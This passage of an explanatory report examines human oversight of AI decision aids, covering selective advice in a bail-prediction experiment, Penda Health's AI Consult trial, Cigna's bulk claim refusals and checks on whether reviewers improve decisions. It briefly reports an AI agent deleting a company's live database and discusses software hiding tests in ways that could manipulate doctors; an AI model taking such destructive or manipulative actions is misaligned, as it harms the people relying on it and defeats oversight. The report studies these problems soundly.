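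In one group, a second program decided when to show it. Noti and Chen had trained this program on 6,250 earlier predictions, so that it could compare a participant's estimate with the algorithm's and judge which was likely to be more accurate. It showed the algorithm's estimate only when it expected that estimate to be better. The table gives the average gap between the final estimate and what the defendant really did (100% for breaking the terms, 0% for keeping them), and the average squared error:

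| When participants saw the algorithm's estimate | Average gap | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 44 points | 0.281 |
| In randomly chosen cases | 42 points | 0.245 |
| Always | 42 points | 0.230 |
| When the program expected it to help | 38 points | 0.219 |
| Only when it really was more accurate | 35 points | 0.175 |

The last policy can't be used in practice because it requires knowing what the defendant will do, but it shows the possible gain from better timing. The trained program showed the algorithm's estimate in 37% of cases and was right about whether to show it 74% of the time. It reduced the squared error by about 5% compared with constant advice. Participants in its group did about as well as the algorithm alone, which had an average gap of about 40 points and a squared error of about 0.2.

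The program also changed the kind of mistakes people made. Noti and Chen counted any estimate above 30% as "high risk". Participants labelled 38% of the defendants who kept to their terms as high risk with constant advice, compared with 23% under the trained program. But they also classed more of the defendants who broke their terms as low risk, 51% under the trained program compared with 42% with constant advice. A court that feared releasing dangerous people more than detaining harmless ones might prefer constant advice, despite its larger average error.

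People responded more strongly to advice when they received less of it. Even among participants who saw advice at random times, those who saw it less often were more likely to adopt it. Showing less advice could help a hospital whose doctors ignore constant alerts, but any bad advice they do see may then do more damage.

Constant advice also led people to imitate the algorithm. The algorithm never estimated anyone's risk as zero, and people who always saw its estimates almost never did either. People without advice chose zero in 10.5% of predictions and were more accurate than usual when they did. Selective advice preserved the habit of choosing zero. However, the participants were not judges and their estimates did not send anyone to jail, so a court would need to test such a program itself before adopting it.

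### Withholding information that people misread

Software can also withhold one piece of information and show the rest. Noti, Donahue and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning*, analyse a doctor who estimates a patient's risk from up to three tests. The true weights of the tests are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, but the doctor believes they are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.15. Leaving out a test adds the square of its true weight to the doctor's average squared error, while including it adds the square of the difference between its true and believed weights.

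Leaving out the first test therefore adds 0.3² = 0.09 to the doctor's error, while including it adds (0.8 − 0.3)² = 0.25. For a single patient, the software should hide this test, even though it is the most informative, because the doctor overreacts to it. The doctor's error is then 0.0925, compared with 0.2525 with all three tests shown.

But if the first test is hidden, the doctor can't learn how much weight to give it. Suppose the doctor learns a test's true weight after using it once. Showing all three tests then produces an error of 0.2525 for the first patient and none afterwards. Hiding the first test produces an error of 0.0925 for the first patient and 0.09 for each one after that. By the third patient, the total error from hiding the test is 0.2725, so showing all three has become the better policy.

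This is a strong argument, especially in schools, against judging silence only by today's mistakes. But in an emergency, the first patient should not suffer so that later patients can have a better doctor. Noti and colleagues suggest relying on what the doctor already understands when immediate results matter most. They also ask whether software that hides informative tests is simplifying the problem or manipulating the doctor. A hospital could avoid much of the risk of manipulation by telling doctors what the software hides and letting them ask to see it.

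### What people read into silence

The basic rule assumes that doctors who receive no advice behave as if the software did not exist. But if the software advises only on easy cases, a doctor who receives no advice knows that the case is hard. This may be useful if the doctor then examines the patient more carefully, but it may cause harm if a nervous doctor orders an invasive test just because the software gave no advice.

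The same problem affects strategic withholding. If a court hides scores between 45% and 55%, a judge who knows the rule can infer that a missing score is close to 50%. This does little harm because a score near 50% favours neither option. If the court hid only scores above 90%, a missing score would be more alarming than most of the visible ones.

The hospital could make silence less informative by also withholding advice in some randomly chosen easy cases. In the example, if it did this in 200 easy cases, only half the empty boxes would belong to hard cases. But this would also cause ten more mistakes (200 × 5%), raising the total from 80 to 90. Telling doctors why the box is empty would usually be better.

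An explanation matters most where doctors may mistake silence for reassurance, as the British mammogram readers may have done when the AI left a cancer unmarked. The screen should always distinguish "the software found nothing suspicious" from "the software did not assess this scan".

### Silence or a warning?

Software can show an uncertain prediction with a warning instead of hiding it. Sargeant and colleagues call this "selective friction" and compare it with abstention. In their version, a yellow flag appears beside any prediction that is too uncertain.

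Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is. If the software gives an outcome a probability *p*, the entropy is *H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*). It is zero when *p* is 0% or 100% and highest, at 1, when *p* is 50%. A system that withheld its advice whenever entropy exceeded 0.88 would do so for predictions between about 30% and 70%.

A prediction can have high entropy even when the software has enough information. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and more data will not improve that estimate. Similarly, software may have good evidence that half of all patients like the current one relapse. Hiding that figure because of its high entropy would deprive the doctor of a reliable fact. Abstention is easier to justify when the software has data on too few similar patients to make a good estimate.

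A warning preserves information, but the earlier example shows how hard it is for a warning to do better than silence. In the hard cases, doctors are wrong 20% of the time and the software 40%. If a warning makes doctors adopt the software's answer in only 20% of those cases instead of 60%, their error rate falls from 32% to 24%, but silence would lower it to 20%. A warning can do better than silence only if it helps doctors work out which uncertain predictions are right, rather than just making them trust all of those predictions less.

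Sargeant and colleagues conclude that warnings are legally preferable under British discrimination law but accept that nobody has shown that warnings improve decisions. People often find uncertainty hard to interpret, and a flag that appears on every second case will lose its effect. The trial in which cues about accuracy improved physicians' diagnoses is encouraging, but it only compared advice with and without the cues, and had no group from whom unreliable advice was withheld. Until a trial includes such a group, a hospital should prefer warnings where doctors can check the prediction, as with a marked spot on a scan, and silence where they cannot.

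A warning can also backfire. Suppose software predicts that a loan applicant will probably repay, but flags the prediction as uncertain. A loan officer who is prejudiced against the applicant now has an excuse to refuse. Sargeant and colleagues consider this the most troubling possibility. They cite the study in which most bail judges did badly when overruling an algorithm, but describe it as a study of lenders. Loan officers may do better or worse than the judges did.

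### When uncertain cases fall mostly on some groups

An AI system's predictions tend to be less certain for people who are poorly represented in its training data. If the system withholds uncertain predictions, humans will more often decide those people's cases without its help. Sargeant and colleagues give the example of two loan applicants who are equally likely to repay. One gets a quick decision with AI assistance, while the other waits for a manual review because the lender has less data on that applicant's group.

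Whether this makes decisions less accurate for the group depends on the basic rule. Suppose the 1,000 cases in the example consist of 800 patients from a majority and 200 from a minority. The hard cases include 80 of the majority and 120 of the minority. With the same error rates as before, the results are:

| Policy | Wrong decisions, majority | Wrong decisions, minority |
|---|---|---|
| Never advise | 11.0% | 16.0% |
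| Always advise | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| Advise only on easy cases | 6.5% | 14.0% |

In this example, constant advice reduces the total number of mistakes, but it helps the majority and harms the minority. Selective advice is the best of the three policies for both groups, although the minority still gets worse decisions than the majority. Showing everyone the same advice for the sake of equal treatment would therefore harm the minority it was meant to protect.

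But if doctors alone were wrong in 40% of the hard cases instead of 20%, silence would increase mistakes, and 60% of the extra mistakes would affect the minority. A hospital should therefore measure the effect of silence within each group before adopting it. The Equality Act 2010 gives British institutions a legal reason to do this. A neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. A lender defending abstention would need evidence that it reduces mistakes and that no less harmful method would work.

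Public bodies also have a duty to look for such problems. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that the force had broken the law by failing to investigate whether its facial recognition software was biased, and did not require proof that it was.

Improving the software is often better than choosing between silence and a warning. A model's 30% risk estimates can be right on average but still include members of one group whose real risk is 10%. Correcting that error would remove many of the uncertain predictions. If the system stayed silent instead, the error would remain and the affected people would go to a slower queue.

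Selective advice does not necessarily remove racial bias either. In Noti and Chen's experiment, every group of participants judged black defendants more harshly than white ones. On a combined measure of this gap, people without advice scored 0.094, people given constant advice scored 0.152, and people advised selectively by the trained program scored 0.145. Most of the extra disparity seen with constant advice was therefore still present with selective advice.

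### Deciding first and hearing only about likely errors

Software can wait until a person has made a provisional decision and interrupt only if that decision looks wrong. The person has to think about the case before seeing any advice, and most cases go ahead without interruption. For example, a judge could enter a provisional sentence and receive an alert only if it fell outside the range for similar cases.

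Noti and Chen asked participants for their own estimate first because this order had produced the most accurate predictions in the earlier experiment. But people may stick to their first answer, and the results are consistent with this concern. Participants who always saw the algorithm's estimate adopted it exactly only 31% of the time when it differed from their own.

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, built a system of this kind called AI Consult. Penda's patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system works. When a clinician finishes a part of the patient's record, such as the diagnosis, OpenAI's GPT-4o checks it in the background. A green tick means the model found no problems, and a yellow bell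 offers advice that the clinician can ignore. A red alert opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, though the clinician can still leave the decision unchanged.

Small details of timing mattered. Penda first tried checking the record when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and was embarrassed to take it back. Early versions also produced too many red alerts about missing details of the patient's history, so Penda raised the threshold. It added the green tick because clinicians were waiting to see whether an alert would appear.

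Independent physicians still found diagnostic errors in about 21% of the visits they reviewed where the final check of the diagnosis was green, compared with 46% where it was red. A green check therefore indicated a safer diagnosis, but a clinician who treated it as proof would have missed many errors.

Korom and colleagues compared clinicians with and without AI Consult across 39,849 visits in early 2025. Physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Those clinicians also learned from the alerts, since the share of their visits that produced a red alert at the first check fell from 45% to 35%. But physicians who reviewed the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error, and patients' reports of feeling better did not differ significantly between the two groups. OpenAI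 funded the study and helped to analyse it.

In the first month, clinicians at Penda often left the problems behind red alerts unresolved, so managers coached them and showed each one how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert then fell to 20%, compared with 40% among clinicians who could not see the alerts. Diagnostic and treatment errors fell significantly only after this campaign. But ranking clinicians by unresolved alerts also penalises them personally for disagreeing with the software, like the *Δ* in the model of the fearful judge. It would be safer to rank them only on alerts that a physician had confirmed were correct.

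### The Penda Health trial

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested whether patients recovered better when clinicians used AI Consult. Their randomised trial ran at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025 and enrolled 9,691 patients. They assigned 52 clinical officers to work with AI Consult and 51 to work without it. Unlike in the earlier study, clinicians received no extra incentives to use the system.

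The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included patients returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, or being harmed by a missed diagnosis or an inappropriate prescription. A panel of Kenyan family physicians judged each case without knowing whether the clinician had used AI.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had AI Consult and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. After adjusting for differences between clinicians and clinics, the researchers found 23% lower odds of failure with the AI, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.13). The estimated effect ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The researchers designed the trial to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

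Physicians who reviewed 2,000 visits gave higher ratings to the diagnoses, treatment plans and notes of clinicians who had the AI. Average spending on antibiotics was 15 cents lower per patient after adjustment, while running the model cost about four cents. The researchers found no serious harm caused by AI Consult, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

Individual patients may still have benefited. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer named Njeri credited the tool with helping her find an infant's heart defect. "That child would have just gone home," she said. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. Such cases are too rare to change the average much in a trial of this size, and a few stories cannot show how often the tool also leads to needless tests for healthy children.

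The panel of physicians examined 1,000 red alerts. They rated 918 as safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 42 as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the clinician's response was unjustified in 716 cases. If the panel was right, Penda's main problem was that clinicians failed to use good advice, and automation bias did much less damage. However, the physicians could see the software's advice when they judged these responses, so it may have influenced them too.

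The trial cannot show whether interrupting only for likely errors is better than advising on everything, because every clinician with the AI used the same design. Penda could test this by automatically showing some randomly chosen clinicians the advice behind every yellow bell, while the others still had to click to see it. If the first group ignored more red alerts or made more mistakes, that would be good evidence for showing minor concerns only when clinicians click.

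## How can an institution check that AI only advises?

Penda's researchers could see how often clinicians followed the software because they had a record of each alert and what the clinician did next. Most hospitals, courts and schools that describe their software as advisory have no such record. They can test that description with six checks, from naming the decision to giving the person it affects a way to contest it. These checks overlap with the legal tests of human involvement, but an institution can run them before anyone sues. Their order matters because an institution cannot measure whether reviewers improve a decision until it has settled what the decision is and who makes it.

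### Who decides what?

An institution should first describe the decision by what happens to a person, not by the product's name. For "discharge support" software, the decision is whether a patient goes home today. For triage software, it is how long each patient waits, even if the hospital thinks of the software as a sorting tool.

The institution should then name two people. One, such as the doctor who sends a patient home, answers for the individual case. The other answers for the system, including the decisions to buy it, configure it and keep it switched on. If a hospital names only the doctor, she will take the blame for a setting that a manager chose.

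Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, explain why the second name matters. They write about AI agents, which carry out a series of steps without waiting for instructions at each one. When such an agent deletes a company's live database, the company may blame the system's "autonomous" behaviour, even though people gave the agent permission to delete things, designed its training and approved its use. Medsker and Virmani warn that when many people each control a part of the system, its failure is "everyone's and no one's". Naming a manager settles who must investigate a failure and put things right, even if that manager did not cause it. A hospital can test its list of names on an old mistake by asking who should have explained it to the patient. The list needs more work if two departments each say the other was responsible.

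### Who sets the options, the ranking and the default?

People can choose freely from the options on a screen without having any say in what appears there. Walton (2026), in *The Decision No One Authored*, gives the example of a recruiter who receives a ranked shortlist of job applicants. The software has learned from the firm's past hiring to predict who will be a "high performer". The recruiter can reject anyone on the list, but she has never examined what the firm counts as high performance, and perhaps nobody else has either.

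Walton, an independent researcher who also runs an AI company, would ask who exercised judgement on five questions: what the system is for, what standard its output must meet, whether the output is right, whether to act on it, and who answers for the result. The recruiter can't reasonably work through all five for every applicant, but her managers can settle the purpose and the standard in advance, provided they do so deliberately and let her question the standard when an applicant doesn't fit it.

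How software ranks cases matters most when staff have no time to look at all of them. In November 2025 the Canadian government published a register of AI systems in its departments and agencies. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all 409 entries. About 86% of the systems are for government employees, and many entries describe the software as helping staff prioritise their work. Staff still decide whether to open an investigation or dismiss a warning. But Das and colleagues argue that software which flags cases helps to "decide what deserves attention", and so affects who comes under scrutiny.

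Das and colleagues give the example of a search tool at Canada's border agency that flags high-risk travellers and goods. It draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register, and produces ranked matches and security flags. The register entry contains almost nothing about how officers review them, so an outsider can't tell whether an officer treats a flag as a hint or as an order to search. The researchers studied the register but did not observe officers. Their analysis is good evidence that the government has left this question open, but it does not measure how much the ranking changes who gets searched.

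A ranking can determine outcomes even when officers make every decision. Suppose 1,000 parcels arrive each day, 30 of them contain illegal goods, and officers have time to open 50. They open the 50 that the software ranks highest and find 15 of the 30. The other 15 go through without an officer deciding anything about them, and the agency's records show no mistake.

The agency could discover the problem by having officers open the top 45 parcels and five chosen at random from the other 955. Suppose the parcels ranked 46th to 50th are usually harmless, so the officers still find 15 illegal ones a day in the top 45. In 200 days they would also open 1,000 random parcels and find illegal goods in about 16, or 1.6%. At that rate, about 15 of the 955 parcels each day are illegal but ranked too low for anyone to open. The same method would work for benefit claims or for pupils whom a school might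 offer extra help.

The default is whatever happens if nobody acts. A claim form might have "refuse" already selected, or an application might lapse after 30 days unless an official intervenes. An institution can test both rankings and defaults by changing them at random. Suppose a university takes 200 applicants with nearly equal scores and places a random half near the top of the list and the rest near the bottom. If the committee admits 35 of the 100 near the top and 15 of the 100 near the bottom, the order of the list determines some of the admissions that the committee believes it is deciding itself.

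### Do reviewers have time, information and competence?

An institution can estimate how much time reviewers have for each case by dividing their working hours by the number of cases. This is more reliable than asking managers whether review is "meaningful". Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School of public policy, said that the people who oversee algorithms such as Gmail's spam protection "are on a tight schedule" (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025). He added that people may not be good at judging which accounts to ban, so more time alone might not help.

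Reviewers also need the original evidence, since a summary may omit what matters, and preferably something the software did not have.

Crafa and Scantamburlo (2025), in *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems*, note that people disagree about what the AI Act's requirement of competent overseers involves. They ran trial sessions with a company, a group of researchers and a class of students. Participants read about an AI system, wrote down the risk they considered most serious, and listened to each other's answers without commenting. This may be good practice for managers deciding whether to buy a system. It is less suitable for testing reviewers, because finding a risk in a described system is a different skill from noticing one wrong recommendation in a pile of 50 files. Planting errors in practice cases would test whether reviewers notice wrong recommendations, and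 would reveal automation bias.

### Cigna's bulk refusals

A process at the American health insurer Cigna shows how little a doctor's signature can prove. Cigna uses the process, called PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), for about 50 low-cost tests and treatments. Software checks whether the treatment a doctor has billed for is on Cigna's list of accepted treatments for the patient's diagnosis. If it is, the software pays the claim. If not, one of Cigna's own doctors, known as medical directors, signs a refusal on the ground that the treatment was not medically necessary.

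In March 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported from internal documents that Cigna's doctors had refused over 300,000 claims in this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that speed, the refusals took about 100 hours in total. Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken 25,000 hours, or full-time work for roughly 70 doctors over the same two months. Former employees said that the medical directors did not see patients' records. "We literally click and submit," one of them told ProPublica, adding that 50 refusals took about ten seconds.

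Cigna disputes this account. In The Cigna Group's *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process*, the company makes several points in reply:

- PxDx matches codes and involves no algorithms or AI.
- It pays 94% of the claims it checks automatically, and its refusals make up less than 1% of all Cigna's claims.
- Medical directors review the claims whose codes do not match, and have no incentive to refuse them.
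- The review happens after treatment, so nobody goes without care, and most patients pay nothing extra because doctors in Cigna's network should not bill them for a refused claim.
- The treating doctor can resubmit the claim with a corrected code or appeal.

Cigna also said a physician reviews each mismatched claim individually and receives no more than 50 at a time, according to Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*. Cigna Healthcare (2023) blamed "media misrepresentations" for the controversy. Cigna (2025) again denied in a court filing that PxDx is an "algorithm".

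This reply is partly persuasive, because automatic approval gets doctors their money sooner and refusing to pay for a blood test is less serious than refusing to authorise an operation. But the complaint is about the claims that PxDx does not pay, and the company's list of facts offers no alternative to the figure of 1.2 seconds for the time its doctors spend on each one. If that figure is right, a doctor finishes a batch of 50 in one minute, which is too little time to review any claim individually. It also matters little whether PxDx counts as AI, since a list of codes can settle an outcome as firmly as a neural network can.

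Cigna's managers made the real decisions earlier, when they chose what to put on the list. In 2014 they considered adding a test for nerve damage, which Cigna had been paying for without looking at patients' files. They estimated that Cigna would then refuse more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, and they added the test. Cigna could have openly defended this as a rule about what its plans cover, but the medical director's signature made each refusal look like a doctor's judgement about one patient.

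Former executives told ProPublica that processing a refusal properly reviewed by a nurse and a doctor could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as the claim itself, so it had been cheaper to pay the claim. Bulk signatures let the company refuse such claims without paying for the review.

Six patients sued Cigna in California, arguing that their plans promised a decision by a medical director and that state law required one from a qualified physician. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025) barred three of them from suing over the use of PxDx because it had not handled their insurance claims, but let the other three continue. Judge Dale Drozd also dismissed all six patients' claims for unpaid benefits but allowed them to amend these, as Bloomberg Law's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial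 Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025) reports. The ruling did not decide whether the bulk refusals were lawful.

### Can a reviewer disagree without paying for it?

Cigna's medical directors received a monthly scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared PxDx cases. A doctor who stopped to open 50 files would have fallen behind colleagues who signed all 50 in a minute, even if the company is right that it gave no reward for refusing claims. Speed targets discourage disagreement, even when nobody intends them to, because disagreeing usually takes longer.

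An institution can look for this penalty by processing the same case twice, once agreeing with the software and once disagreeing, and counting the clicks, words and approvals each requires. Suppose agreeing takes one click and disagreeing requires six minutes of writing. A reviewer who disagrees in 40 of 1,000 cases then spends four hours writing explanations. If her schedule doesn't allow for the extra work, she has a good reason to agree next time. The institution should also check whether the staff who disagreed most often received more complaints, worse evaluations or fewer promotions.

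Demanding reasons can be reasonable, since careless departures harm people too. One fair arrangement is to ask for reasons in a random 5% of cases, whether or not the reviewer agreed with the software. That would take five hours per 1,000 cases, not much more than before, and would make agreeing no easier than disagreeing. But the institution would lose most of the explanations for departures, which are often the best evidence of what the software gets wrong. It may be better to keep asking for those explanations and give reviewers time to write them.

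### What does the review change?

An override rate shows only that staff sometimes disagree with the software, though many institutions report it as if a healthy rate proved that review worked. Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations about benefit claims, and 100 of them are wrong. Two reviewers, Ruth and Colin, each see all 1,000 and override 40. Because there are only two possible answers, every override either corrects a wrong recommendation or replaces a right one with an error.

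| | Ruth | Colin |
|---|---|---|
| Departures | 40 | 40 |
| Errors corrected | 25 | 10 |
| Errors added | 15 | 30 |
| Errors left (100 − corrected + added) | 90 | 120 |

Ruth and Colin both have an override rate of 4%, but Ruth prevents 10 errors overall and Colin causes 20. A manager who saw only the rate would think they were equally good.

Colin finds the software's errors more often than chance would predict. The software is wrong in 10% of cases, so 40 claims picked at random would include about four errors, while the 40 on which he departed from the software included ten. But he is still wrong three times out of four when he departs from it. The institution could send those 40 decisions to a colleague before they take effect. If the colleague could tell which ten were right, the total would fall from 120 errors to 90. The institution would lose that opportunity if it simply removed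 Colin's power to disagree.

To fill in such a table, someone has to find out which answers were right. Later events show this for some decisions. For others, independent experts can judge the case, preferably without knowing which answer came from the software. They should examine every departure, because departures are few and the most informative. They should also examine a random sample of agreements, because Ruth left 75 of the software's errors in place, and a review of only her departures would miss them all.

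Ruth was right in 25 of her 40 departures, or 63%, but with so few cases her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to 76%, so she might be doing slight harm. Colin was right in 25% of his, and his true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 40%, so he is almost certainly making the results worse. An institution should collect more cases before praising Ruth, but it already has enough evidence to change how it uses Colin's judgement.

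The institution should also count wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals separately. If the 15 errors Ruth added cut off disabled people's income and the 25 she corrected were small overpayments, her review did more harm than good. The institution can find cases where a reviewer deferred to the software by having reviewers record their own answers before they see the software's, as the triage nurse did.

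### Can the person affected contest the result?

Even a good reviewer misses some mistakes, and the person affected is often the first to notice them. She needs to know that software contributed to the decision, which facts counted against her, and how to reach someone who can change the result before it harms her.

Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had trouble with the last of these. His doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency, and a blood test confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill. When he appealed, a different Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although the test was meant to find out whether he had one. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read his records and decided that it had been necessary, and Cigna eventually paid.

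Few patients would persist for seven months over $350, and Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx refusal. At that rate, 300,000 refusals would lead to about 15,000 appeals, and the other 285,000 people would either accept the result or give up. A low appeal rate is therefore poor evidence that decisions are right. An insurer could learn more by having outside doctors check 500 refusals that nobody had appealed. If 50 were wrong, about 28,500 of the 285,000 probably would be too.

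People also need to learn about the software in time to challenge its use. Randall Rentsch, one of the patients who sued Cigna, had received a letter mentioning PxDx, but he says he learned only from ProPublica's article that Cigna was using an algorithm to review claims. Cigna argued that it was too late for him to sue over his benefits, because his plan allowed three years and it had refused his claim in February 2018, more than five years before the lawsuit. A more useful letter would explain in plain words that software had found a mismatch between his treatment and his diagnosis, and list the diagnoses that would have matched.

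Cigna's letters tell doctors that they can resubmit a claim with an updated code. This helps when the doctor entered the wrong code, but not when the list is wrong. If an appeal shows that the list omits a good reason for a test, the insurer should correct the list and reopen other claims it refused because of that omission, so that patients who didn't appeal also benefit.

### Should agencies first prove that oversight works?

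These checks can also show that human review is failing, which Green (2021) thinks governments should expect. He surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and the evidence suggests that people cannot provide the oversight required. As a result, he argued, the policies make faulty and controversial software seem acceptable without fixing it, and help agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility for the harm.

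Suppose a city council objects that a benefits system gets 10% of claims wrong. The agency replies that a trained official will check every recommendation, and the council approves the system. If the official is Colin, the error rate rises to 12%. Without the promise of review, the council might have rejected the software. When a family loses its income by mistake, the agency can blame Colin.

Green would require two stages before an agency adopts an algorithm. The agency would first have to justify using one for the decision at all and show evidence that its proposed human oversight will work. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. Both Green and Penn put the burden of proof on those who want the software, but only Green specifies what they must prove.

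One reply is that imperfect review still catches some errors. Ruth misses 75 of 100, but the people affected by the 25 she catches are much better off. Green, citing a 2020 study by Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues, concedes that child welfare staff in Allegheny County overrode many of an algorithm's errors. A technical fault had caused the county's software to display some wrong risk scores, and staff were less likely to follow the recommendation in those cases.

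This reply shows that review can be worth having, but not that any particular agency's review is. An agency has to count the errors a reviewer introduces as well as those he catches. Colin catches ten but introduces more, so claimants end up worse off. The agency also has to compare the result with the right alternative. If officials working without software would get 150 of the 1,000 claims wrong, the agency could truthfully say that the software with Colin's review, at 120 errors, is an improvement. The council should also know that the software alone would make only 100 errors, and that Ruth's review would reduce them to 90.

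Green's demand for proof is therefore reasonable for a new system. An agency could give its officials 1,000 old claims with known answers, along with the software's recommendations and the same time limits they will have on the job, and see whether they make fewer errors than the software alone. Officials may be more careful in a test than in their daily work, so the agency should repeat the measurement during a limited trial with real claims, and again whenever it updates the software or increases the workload.

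The demand is less suitable for software already in use. If the agency removed Ruth until it had proved that her review worked, claimants would probably face ten more errors per 1,000 decisions in the meantime. It makes more sense to keep her review, measure how well it works, and withhold the software's advice or switch the system off if the results are bad.

Either way, the rule will achieve little if agencies can ignore it. Canada already requires federal departments to assess the impact of automated decision systems, but Das and colleagues cite a study of 303 automated tools in which only 4% had a publicly available government assessment. Under Green's proposal, a department would need approval before adopting a tool, so failing to publish the evidence would delay its adoption.
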